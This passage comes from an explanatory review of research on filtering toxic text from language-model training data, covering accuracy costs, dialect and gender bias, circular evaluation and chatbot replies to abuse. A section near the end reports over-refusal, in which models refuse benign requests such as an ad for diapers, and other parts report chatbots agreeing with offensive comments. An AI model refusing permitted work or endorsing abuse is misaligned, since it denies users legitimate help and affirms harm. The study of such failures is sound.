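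Ngo and colleagues suspected that filtered models might be losing points for failing to predict abuse, because 2.3% of the examples in one test contained words from the list. When they removed such examples and compared two smaller models, the gap hardly changed on either test, so the filtered model really had become slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, filtering with the word list lowered accuracy from 48.97% to 46.15% on the full test, and from 48.89% to 46.17% without the examples containing listed words.

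In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested a more ordinary filter at three strengths. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. The table gives the toxicity probability at each threshold.

| Threshold | Documents kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | No prompt |
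|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

On non-toxic prompts, most of the drop in toxicity came from the mildest filter. Removing the first 15% of documents lowered the toxicity probability by 0.16, removing the next 28% lowered it by another 0.08, and removing the next 35% lowered it by only 0.03. A model trained on only the cleanest 22% of C4 still wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for 41% of toxic prompts.

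Checking the model's output reduced toxicity more than the strictest data filter did, and it required no retraining. The unfiltered model generated up to four continuations of each prompt, and a second classifier picked one with a low toxicity score. This lowered the toxicity probability to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and 0.31 on toxic ones. Combining the output check with the strictest data filter lowered these figures to 0.01 and 0.08.

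At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per model, and their average toxicity rating fell along with Perspective's. The annotators also found the filtered models' writing about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the unfiltered model's, with differences of no more than four percentage points.

Filtering made the model worse at predicting text, especially toxic text. The standard measure of this is loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic test documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic. This means the model gave the correct next token about 16% less probability on harmless text (e^−0.17 ≈ 0.84) and 59% less on toxic text (e^−0.9 ≈ 0.41). The researchers wanted the model to get worse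 at toxic text, but it also lost some general ability. Its overall loss was about that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

That is the effect of discarding 78% of the documents, which few developers would consider. Milder filters do much less harm. At a threshold of 0.2, loss on the least toxic documents rose by only 0.03.

### Five thresholds and an inverse filter

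The most detailed evidence on milder filters comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters to study the age, sources, quality and toxicity of training data. The main toxicity experiment used C4 without its usual word-list filter and removed documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. One more model used an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of the text with the lowest toxicity scores.

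The researchers tested three abilities. For question answering, they trained each model further on one set of questions and tested it on about 30 other sets. For toxic generation, they counted the toxic continuations each model wrote for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and for prompts about gender, race and religion. For toxicity identification, they fine-tuned the models on labelled examples and tested whether the models could tell toxic text from harmless text. The table shows the percentage change relative to the unfiltered model.

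| Filter | Text kept | Question answering | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −9.0 | −0.9 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −23.8 | −1.6 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −35.0 | −1.8 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −52.1 | −5.2 |
| Inverse (least toxic text) | 92% | +1.7 | +15.6 | +1.4 |

(A shorter table in the conference version, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), gives −2.7 for the model that kept 76% of the text. This looks like a slip, because the fuller results give −2.7 only for 61%.)

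A developer who cares only about toxic output would find filtering at 0.5 worthwhile, since it cut toxic generation by about a third and lowered question-answering performance by 2%. The last step, from 0.5 to 0.3, is less worthwhile. It reduced toxic generation by another 17 points, but it removed another 15% of the corpus and nearly tripled the damage to toxicity identification.

Removing the most toxic 2% of the text made no difference to toxic generation. Nearly all of the gain came from removing text with lower scores, much of which is probably harmless. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Google normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic. A score of 0.5 therefore means that a text is equally typical of the toxic and harmless halves. If 4% of a web corpus is toxic, a page with that score is only about 4% likely to be toxic. A page with a score of 0.9 is nine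 times as typical of toxic text as of harmless text, which raises its chance of being toxic to about 27%. Real scores won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it helps explain why strict filters remove so much.

Filtering hurt toxicity identification more on some datasets than on others. With the strictest filter, the chance that a model ranked a random toxic example above a random harmless one fell from 91.1% to 90.2% on ToxiGen, but from 84.2% to 75.6% on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of messages meant to fool classifiers. The models had already been fine-tuned on labelled examples of the same kind, so fine-tuning did not make up for what they had missed in pretraining. This matters to anyone building a moderation tool on a filtered model.

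Word lists gave a similar but slightly worse trade-off. C4's usual list removed 21% of the text, reduced toxic generation by 25.6% and lowered toxicity identification by 1.8%. The classifier at a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic generation nearly as much while removing only 14% of the text. On the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, web pages and research papers, the strictest filter removed 40% of the text but reduced toxic generation by only 31%.

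Two studies that filtered C4 found closely matching drops in toxicity. When Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind removed 43% of the documents, the toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.20 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.56 on toxic ones. When Longpre and colleagues removed 39% of the text, it fell from 0.42 to 0.20 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.85 to 0.55 on toxic ones. Because the models had different designs, this agreement is good evidence that the effect is real.

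The thresholds, however, were 0.1 and 0.3. The DeepMind team started from a version of C4 that had already been filtered with the word list, so there was less toxic text left for Perspective to flag. Google may also have changed the scoring model between the two studies. A developer therefore can't copy a threshold from a paper and expect to remove the same amount of text.

### Is the problem losing toxic text, or losing text?

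Longpre and colleagues caution that the drop in question answering may simply come from having less data. They did not train a model on a random 61% of C4, which would have helped settle this. They also trained each model only once, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary by chance. The +0.2 for the mildest filter may be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for a score that falls at every further step.

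Results from their other models suggest that the amount of text removed doesn't fully explain the change in question-answering scores. A quality filter that removed 27% of C4 raised these scores by 1.2%, and one that removed 54% still raised them by 0.7%. In the Pile, leaving out academic papers (13% of the text) raised the score by 0.2, but leaving out books (7% of the text) lowered it by 2.7.

A toxicity filter might also remove useful text, such as books. Of all the sources in the Pile, books had the most profane, toxic and sexual content, yet a quality classifier rated them highly. Novels are well edited and often contain swearing and sex. Removing the books cut toxic generation by 6.2%, the largest drop from removing any one source. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as the average document and had higher text quality than documents with low scores.

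According to the published settings, every model trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens. The models with smaller corpora therefore trained on as much text as the others, but that text was less varied and probably repeated more often.

Quality filters raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%, so a developer who filters for both quality and toxicity may lose part of the benefit of filtering for toxicity. Longpre and colleagues recommend preserving a model's ability to identify toxicity during pretraining and dealing with toxic generation later.

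### Would larger models behave the same way?

A model with 1.5 billion parameters is small in 2026. Recent filtering studies offer some clues about larger models, but most of them are about removing something other than toxic text.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tests whether developers with plenty of computing power need filters. The researchers trained models on Common Crawl and on filtered versions of it, keeping the relative sizes of the datasets the same, and progressively increased the computation. Their results suggest that although some filters help small training runs, using all the text may eventually work better. Filtering leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of computing power runs out of new text sooner. Models also seem to tolerate a lot of low-quality text.

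If that holds for toxic text, losing data would matter more as budgets grow. But such a study measures success by general ability, and a very capable model can still produce insults.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping their other abilities, a goal closer to that of removing toxicity. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. On medical text, their largest filtered models performed only as well as unfiltered ones trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For the same reduction in medical ability, removing individual tokens harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents did.

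Token-level filtering would let a developer remove a slur from a novel and keep the other 100,000 words. But toxicity has less of a vocabulary of its own than medicine does, because people can be abusive about anything, often in ordinary words. If filtering toxic text did have the same effects as filtering medical text, larger filtered models might lose more of their ability both to write abuse and to recognise it.

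Toxic text may add little to a model's general knowledge. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), a model trained on no toxic data scored 31.2% on MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, and one trained on 20% toxic data scored 32.8%. Guessing would score 25%, though, so both results are too close to chance to show much about small differences in knowledge.

### Whose language is lost

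The average scores don't show that the loss is uneven. Filters remove harmless writing by some people more often than by others, so the models train on less of those people's writing.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the text that the word list had removed from C4. A single listed word was enough to remove a whole document. The study found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text discussing LGBTQ+ identities.

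The list is also more likely to remove long documents. Dodge and colleagues built a version of C4 without the list, which had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens. The normal version had 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list therefore removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest.

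Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, a 430-word page would have about a 4% chance of removal and a 5,000-word essay about a 39% chance.

A trained classifier can make the same mistake in subtler ways. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic: further training on non-toxic comments, two methods of steering the model as it writes, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. All four depend on labelled comments, as most toxicity classifiers do, although none of them filters a pretraining corpus.

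The researchers compared tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and collected harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Their main measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. The other steering method had an adjustable strength. Before steering, perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-Aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high.

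Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They found that all four methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower on the prompts in African American English, and the models tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace these failures to two problems in the labeled data. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. A lot of abuse also targets minorities, so the names of minority groups appear unusually often in toxic comments even when every label is right.

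A made-up example shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 2% of the toxic comments and 0.2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 comments, 200 toxic ones and 180 harmless ones contain the word. A classifier that used only this word would give a comment containing it a 53% chance of being toxic, compared with 10% for comments in general. That estimate matches the data, but the classifier would also apply it to a harmless sentence like "My brother is gay and lives in Leeds."

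Filtering a pretraining corpus has similar effects. Welbl and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. Their unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and actors about equally well (a loss of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. The unfiltered model did best on sentences about Hispanic Americans, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but filtering raised the loss most on those sentences. Filtering also widened the already large gap between African American English and White-Aligned English. They report that African American English made up only 0.07% of the documents in C4, so the model had few examples of it even before filtering.

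A filter can be unfair and still raise the loss only slightly, as Welbl and colleagues show for filters that check a model's output. If a filter lets every possible text through with a probability of at least ε, the filtered system gives each text at least ε times its original probability. Over a text of n tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. For example, if a filter blocks each text about women with 99% probability and lets everything else through, the system will hardly ever mention women. But ε is 0.01, so for a text of 100 tokens the loss rises by at most ln(100)/100, or about 0.05 per token.

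The uneven treatment of dialects continues in newer corpora. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that modern open corpora underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language.

Stranisci and Hardmeier provide the most direct comparison of filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl and identified the people named in them. They looked up each person's gender and origin in an open database, then counted how many mentions of them seven filters would remove. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for some ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

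| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
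| Quality filter based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The researchers conclude that toxicity filters systematically make women less visible in training data. Women as a whole did lose a larger share of mentions than men under both word lists and all three classifiers, but the size of the difference varies a lot, and it almost disappears with Perspective. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering, and C4's word list, which removed the most text of the five filters, would lower that to about 21.2%.

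Part of the gap comes from pornography. The most common matches for C4's word list included "sex", "porn" and "nude", and pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. The figures therefore combine the loss of ordinary text about women with the loss of pages that many developers would remove anyway.

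The quality filters removed far more text, especially text about men. The one based on Reddit links would raise women's share of mentions from 21.5% to about 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier warn against attributing this to harm detection, because the quality filters left most of the toxic sentences in place.

The low figures for Perspective don't show that it is unbiased, either. The researchers removed only sentences with a score of 0.8 or more, a much milder filter than DeepMind's thresholds of 0.05 to 0.2. They also counted only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, so the experiment can't measure the loss of posts by ordinary people in African American English, where the other studies found the most damage.

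### When the same classifier filters and grades

Developers could correct many of these mistakes if they noticed them. But Hartmann and colleagues argue that developers can't see them when the same tool filters the training data and then grades the model, which they call circular evaluation. Longpre's team and DeepMind's team each used Perspective API for both jobs.

When Perspective is used both to filter the training data and to test the model, the veiled insults it misses get past both steps. If it wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people, the filter removes them and the model writes fewer of them. The model's toxicity score then improves, even though the lost text was harmless.

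A hypothetical model writes 1,000 replies, 50 of them toxic. A toxicity classifier catches 30 of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones. The developer then retrains the model on data filtered with that classifier, and every kind of reply the classifier flags becomes 80% rarer.

| Replies per 1,000 | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 30 | 6 |
| Toxic but missed | 20 | 20 |
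| Harmless but flagged | 30 | 6 |
| Total that the classifier flags | 60 | 12 |
| Total that are really toxic | 50 | 26 |

The classifier measures an 80% fall in toxicity, but the real fall is 48%. The model has also stopped writing 24 harmless replies, and the developer has counted their loss as part of the improvement.

Hartmann and colleagues make this argument in a position paper and don't test it. The human ratings from Welbl and colleagues show that the classifier's errors can also make a filtered model look more toxic than it is. For strongly filtered models, annotators judged that most of the continuations Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic at all. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Much of the toxicity that Perspective still reported was false alarms, so for high-scoring text the filter had worked better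 than the scores suggested.

Perspective's scores for different dialects were also misleading. It gave the filtered model a toxicity probability of 0.22 on prompts in African American English and 0.14 on prompts in White-Aligned English. Human raters found little difference between the dialects, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04 on 100 continuations each. A developer who trusted the automatic scores might have filtered even more to close the gap, and removed more African American English in the process.

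Filtering reduces toxicity even when the filter and the evaluation use different methods. Ngo and colleagues filtered with trigger phrases and a word list, and graded with Perspective. Longpre's team got a 25.6% reduction with a word list unrelated to Perspective. Human raters also agreed that DeepMind's models had become less toxic. The exact size of the reduction remains uncertain, especially the 52% for the strictest filter in Longpre's study, which no human raters checked. The losses in question answering and toxicity identification are more certain, because those tests were not graded with Perspective.

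Human ratings solve the problem only if people read the right samples. To save effort, the DeepMind team gave its annotators a disproportionate number of continuations with high Perspective scores. This helps to find false alarms, but it is a poor way to find veiled abuse, which gets low scores. To find what a filter has missed, annotators also need to read many outputs that the classifier rates as safe.

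## Does removing toxic text make a model's replies unrealistic?

Removing toxic text makes a model's replies unrealistic only in some circumstances. Filtering can delete the conversations that show a model how to answer hostility, and a small dialogue dataset may have few of them to begin with. But in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) discarded up to 70% of a chatbot's pretraining conversations, and the chatbot predicted ordinary chat as well as before. The best-documented failure is agreeing with abuse, which chatbots trained without a toxicity filter also do.

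Villate-Castillo and colleagues state this objection in one sentence and don't test it. To test it, researchers could train three otherwise identical chatbots: one on every conversation, one on filtered conversations, and one on a random sample the same size as the filtered set. Raters who didn't know which model was which would judge replies to hostile and ordinary messages. If only the filtered model did badly, the cause would be the missing toxic conversations. If the model trained on the random sample did equally badly, the cause would be a general shortage of data.

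### How a filter can delete good replies

Suppose someone on a cycling forum writes, "Only an idiot would ride in this weather." Another person answers, "I've ridden in snow for ten years and never fallen. No need for name-calling." The first person replies, "Fair enough. Sorry, long day."

The damage from filtering depends on what the filter removes. Suppose someone posts an insult, gets a calm answer, and the thread ends with an apology. Only the insult is toxic, but a filter that scores whole threads may delete all three messages. The model would then lose an example of answering an insult calmly and an example of apologizing.

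| What the filter removes | What remains of the example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The whole thread | Nothing | The model sees neither the rebuttal nor the apology |
| The toxic message | The rebuttal and the apology | The rebuttal objects to an insult that is no longer there |
| The toxic words | A broken first sentence and both replies | "No need for name-calling" makes little sense |
| Replies that are toxic themselves | All three messages | The insult stays in the data as context |

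The last option suits chatbots trained on pairs, each containing the conversation so far and the next reply. Xu and colleagues used a stricter rule, dropping a pair if either part was offensive, which would delete both civil replies in the example. Some filters remove far more than a thread. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) mentions a blocklist of 13 million web domains and warns that blocklists and keyword matching can exclude a lot of data.

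Removing only the toxic words would preserve the most text. For *SAFECONV*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) had annotators label 160,000 Chinese dialogues and mark the words that made a reply unsafe. When the researchers hid those words from a safety classifier, it stopped flagging 96.7% of the 1,988 replies it had previously flagged. But when a reply is toxic only in context, such as "Why not?" in answer to a harmful suggestion, the marked words are usually a whole clause or sentence, so removing them leaves little or nothing.

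### Do filtered chatbots still make sense?

"Unrealistic" could describe at least five failures, and researchers can measure each of them:

- **Incoherent:** raters find that the reply makes no sense or doesn't follow from the conversation.
- **Generic:** the model gives the same few replies to many different messages.
- **Off-topic:** the reply ignores the message or changes the subject.
- **Agreeing with abuse:** the reply supports an offensive statement.
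- **Refusing harmless requests:** the model turns down something it could safely do.

Xu and colleagues come closest to testing coherence. They trained chatbots with 400 million parameters on Reddit conversations filtered in two different ways. One filter removed offensive exchanges and kept 70% of the data. The other removed every message by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, and kept 30%.

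On ordinary conversations between crowdworkers, perplexity was 17.2 for both filtered models and 17.3 for the unfiltered one. The words in the models' replies overlapped with those in the human replies about equally (0.154 and 0.157 for the filtered models, 0.153 for the unfiltered one). These figures measure coherence only indirectly, but they show no sign that filtering left the models with too little data. The human ratings from Welbl and colleagues are consistent with this, although their models were continuing web pages rather than answering people.

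Xu and colleagues argue that filtering alone isn't enough for a chatbot. They cite studies suggesting that one in ten conversations with chatbots may include unprovoked abuse, and they expect a model that has never seen hostile language to respond to it badly, perhaps by copying it. They didn't ask people to test the filtered models on hostile messages. On Reddit threads, many of which are hostile, a classifier flagged 15.9% of the unfiltered model's replies and 5.8% of those from the model trained without offensive exchanges. This is evidence against the worry about copying, but the classifier only detects offensive language, so it can't show whether the polite replies were sensible.

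### Agreeing with the abuse

A polite reply can be the wrong one if it endorses an insult. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had two models, GPT-3 and DialoGPT, add a reply to each of 2,000 Reddit threads. DialoGPT is a chatbot whose developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. Five crowdworkers per thread judged which messages were offensive and which agreed with earlier ones.

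People agreed with the comment in 42% of their replies to offensive comments and 13% of their replies to harmless ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one. Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment tend not to answer it. If so, good replies to offensive comments are already scarce before anyone filters the data.

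Filtering by phrase seems to have cleaned up DialoGPT's vocabulary more than its opinions. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's. (The two models also differ in size and training data, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.)

Baheti and colleagues then trained DialoGPT further on replies that a classifier had marked as safe, and tested it on 500 threads ending in an offensive comment. Offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but replies that agreed with the comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When they trained it on replies that were both safe and neutral towards the previous comment, agreement fell to 9.0%.

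This is the best evidence that cleaning data can make replies worse, but it is weak. The rise in agreement is 23 replies out of 500, and the classifier that counted them was often wrong about agreement. Human judges didn't check the model trained only on safe replies. For the model trained on safe and neutral replies, they found a smaller improvement, with agreement falling from 21.2% to 17.2%.

Filtering could make a model agree with abusive comments more often. A reply like "I know, right?" contains nothing offensive, so a filter is likely to keep it, while a reply condemning a slur often repeats the slur and may be removed. For example, a hypothetical filter applied to 1,000 replies to abusive comments might remove 80% of the abusive replies, 40% of the civil objections and 5% of everything else, including inoffensive agreement.

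| Reply to an abusive comment | Before filtering | After filtering | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 300 | 60 | 30% | 9% |
| Politely agrees | 200 | 190 | 20% | 27% |
| Civilly objects | 60 | 36 | 6% | 5% |
| Neutral | 440 | 418 | 44% | 59% |

The filter removes most of the abuse, but a model trained on the remaining replies would learn to agree more often and object slightly less often.

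Classifiers do seem to make this kind of mistake. In *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) built a chatbot that objects to harmful remarks, and a classifier labelled 19.3% of its replies offensive. They think many of these were false alarms on sentences such as "It's not right to think gays are animals." A filter using that classifier would delete some of the most useful training examples, replies that object to harmful remarks.

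Kim and colleagues attribute chatbots' agreeableness to overwhelmingly positive training data. To fill the gap, they had crowdworkers write constructive replies to harmful messages generated by GPT-3, producing 58,137 dialogues. They then trained a chatbot on these dialogues and ordinary conversations. On hostile Reddit threads, it agreed 4.6% of the time and disagreed 38.7% when it wrote out the relevant social rule before replying. An early BlenderBot agreed 24.2% of the time and disagreed 14.0%. Both chatbots started from the same type of model pretrained on Reddit, so most of the difference probably comes from the later training. A lack of good examples is therefore a likely cause of agreement with abuse, but the results don't show that filtering caused that lack.

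### Generic replies and changes of subject

Chatbots also respond badly when people object to their replies. Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) found in *SaFeRDialogues* that BlenderBot apologised in only 19.2% of such cases and often ignored the complaint or defended itself. They point out that people respond the same way in the Reddit conversations used for training.

Crowdworkers wrote complaints about offensive messages, and other crowdworkers wrote gracious answers to serve as better training examples. After further training on these 7,881 dialogues, mixed equally with ordinary chat, BlenderBot apologised about 90% of the time. In 83% of comparisons, raters judged its replies more likely than the original model's to lead to a civil conversation, and they found the retrained model no less engaging.

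However, the new replies were repetitive. Five stock apologies made up 85% of them, and all five contained the words "I'm sorry, I", which appeared in only 2% of the crowdworkers' answers. The training data was varied, so a lack of varied examples can't explain the repetition. Ung and colleagues say that choosing words differently during generation could produce more variety. The model also apologised when it had done nothing wrong. For example, it apologised after a user replied "Oh that's so sexist!" to its statement that women could not vote until 1920.

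Other generic replies come from the text developers substitute for toxic text. Xu and colleagues replaced half of the flagged replies in the pretraining data with an invitation to discuss a random topic and discarded the rest. The resulting model changed the subject so often that the overlap between its replies and human ones in ordinary chat fell from 0.153 to 0.072. Further training on ordinary conversations, with a controlled number of topic changes, corrected this.

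Replacing a flagged reply with a template after the model has written it has a similar effect. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Intrinsic Alignments within Text Corpus*, measured variety as the number of different word pairs divided by the total. Four safety classifiers combined with templates lowered this figure for BlenderBot from 0.54 to between 0.24 and 0.27.

Replies written for the specific conversation avoid much of this problem. Zhang and colleagues used the safe alternatives in their dataset to train a model that rewrites unsafe replies. On a five-point scale, raters scored 100 successful rewrites about the same as the originals for fluency (3.25 for the rewrites, 3.27 for the originals) and coherence (2.29 and 2.27), and slightly lower for informativeness (2.75 and 2.85). Some failed rewrites only deleted the insult, so that "He is such a stupid person" became "He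 is such a person."

### Refusing harmless requests

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as denying a benign request that sounds harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* measures it with 962 prompts from one test, OR-Bench, and 214 from another, XSTest, and counts evasive answers as well as direct refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 5,914 benign prompts to six models and found that models have little room left to improve on the classic tests, which is making those tests less informative.

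Missing data is unlikely to be the main cause of over-refusal. Deleting toxic text adds no examples of refusal to a corpus, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that base models don't reliably produce the standard refusal phrases. Models learn those phrases mostly in post-training. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model for businesses, explains that much safety training data shows refusal as the preferred answer, which can make a model refuse too readily. The developers countered this by adding helpful answers to questions about safety topics and to harmless requests worded like unsafe ones.

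Filtering might still contribute. Longpre and colleagues found that filtered models were worse at recognising toxicity, and a model that can't distinguish abuse from a discussion of abuse could refuse both. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, a model with safety measures built into its pretraining, refused to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style and to design a diaper advertisement. These examples don't show which part of SafeLM's training caused the refusals.

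Developers often use both data filtering and safety training, which makes it hard to tell which one causes unrealistic replies. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers filtered Beam's pretraining data, trained a second copy of the model for safety, and merged what it had learned into the final model. A proper test would need four models, two trained on filtered data and two on unfiltered data, with only one of each pair given safety training.

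### Does a larger corpus solve the problem?

The main argument against the objection is that web corpora are large enough for plenty of good replies to survive filtering, but this may not be true of a small dialogue dataset. When Baheti and colleagues searched 5 million Reddit threads for replies that clearly disagreed with the previous comment, they found only about 10,000, or one in 500 threads. At that rate, a dataset of 10,000 threads would have 20 such replies, and a filter that removed half would leave 10. The true number could be higher, because the search counted only replies the classifier was confident about. But many of the disagreements may have been with harmless comments, in which case calm answers to abuse would be even rarer.

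Suppose a corpus has three trillion tokens, like Dolma, and only one token in a million belongs to a calm answer to abuse. The corpus would still contain 3 million such tokens, or 100,000 replies of 30 tokens each. Even a filter that removed 90% of these replies would leave 10,000, more than the number of dialogues Ung and colleagues collected. Dolma's own content filters were far milder than that.

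Stricter filters leave less text to train on. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) calls it a major challenge to filter without "over-censoring informative content", and describes a filter that uses the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss as little unsafe text as possible. Like a second pass of filtering, this also removes more harmless text.

Making a skewed corpus larger also doesn't correct the skew. If every number in the table of 1,000 replies were a million times larger, polite agreement would still rise from 20% to 27%. A model learns which replies usually follow an insult, so it can be trained on thousands of civil objections and still agree more often than it objects.

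The objection is therefore plausible for a small dialogue dataset filtered by removing whole threads, but the claim that moderate filtering leaves a web-scale corpus short of data is weak. Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and none of it measures how a large modern model trained on filtered data responds to abuse.

Even if good replies are missing, developers can add them after pretraining. Kim's and Ung's teams did this with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of dialogues. Villate-Castillo and colleagues also trained BlenderBot on ProsocialDialog, and on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive, before using reinforcement learning.

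## Can rewritten or machine-written text fill the gap?

Machine-written text can replace some of what a filter removes. Models are good at turning toxic text into clean text, but worse at producing the variety of abuse that people write. Developers use them for three jobs:

- **Rewriting a corpus:** a model rewords toxic passages and keeps the information in them, so that the developer doesn't have to delete them.
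- **Writing toxic examples:** a model invents abuse, which developers use to train toxicity classifiers or detoxifiers (models that reword toxic text).
- **Writing clean counterparts:** a model writes a polite version of each real toxic sentence, and developers train a detoxifier on the pairs.

### Rewriting arguments from 4chan

*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) tested corpus rewriting at Google DeepMind. The method aims to replace each text with one that meets some requirement, such as being non-toxic, and otherwise stays as close to the original as possible. In practice, the researchers prompted a capable model and relied on it to do both.

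Their raw material came from /pol/, a board on the website 4chan that is notorious for racist and sexist posts. They sampled 100,000 discussions and took one message and one reply from each. For every pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro did three things:

1. It listed any true facts in the messages.
2. It turned each fact into a question with a short answer.
3. It rewrote both messages in neutral language, with instructions to keep the facts, the other details and the casual style, and to add no opinions.

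For comparison, the researchers also had Gemini invent 100,000 short online conversations, using a prompt that asked for unpredictable topics. The table gives each dataset's average Perspective API score and the average overlap in word pairs between two randomly chosen examples.

| | Original messages | Rewritten messages | Invented conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective score | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
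| Overlap between examples | 0.0037 | 0.0038 | 0.012 |

Rewriting lowered the average toxicity score by about a third, to slightly below that of the conversations Gemini had invented, but an average doesn't show how many severely toxic messages remained. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals, while the invented conversations overlapped with one another three times as much. Each rewrite starts from a different real message, so its topic and details come from something a person wrote.

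Jiang and colleagues checked whether useful knowledge survived by training a smaller Gemini model on the rewritten messages and asking it 5,000 of the extracted questions. It answered 92% correctly, more than it had before the training. But Gemini wrote the questions and the rewrites in response to the same prompt, so a fact it overlooked could be missing from both. Some questions were also poor tests. One asked which restaurant has a Grand Slam menu, which a model could easily know without reading 4chan. Another asked where multinational mining companies operate, with "Africa" listed as the correct answer because someone had predicted they would move there.

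The 4chan experiment did not include a model trained on a filtered version of the messages, so it can't show that rewriting preserves more knowledge than deletion. The same paper makes a similar comparison for private information. The researchers invented 10,000 companies and treated the name of each company's next chief executive as secret. A model trained on the original descriptions answered 32% of questions about public facts, and one trained on rewritten descriptions answered 25% without revealing any secret names. A model trained on text from which a standard detector had removed personal information answered none of them, because the detector had removed public names too. Toxicity is harder than a name to separate from the rest of a text, so rewriting may have a smaller advantage over deletion when the goal is to remove toxicity.

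Training on the rewritten messages also made the smaller model sound more human. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used to detect machine-written replies, missed 31% of the trained model's replies, compared with 4% before training. This is some evidence that cleaned data can produce realistic replies, although a reply can sound human without being sensible.

### What politeness changes

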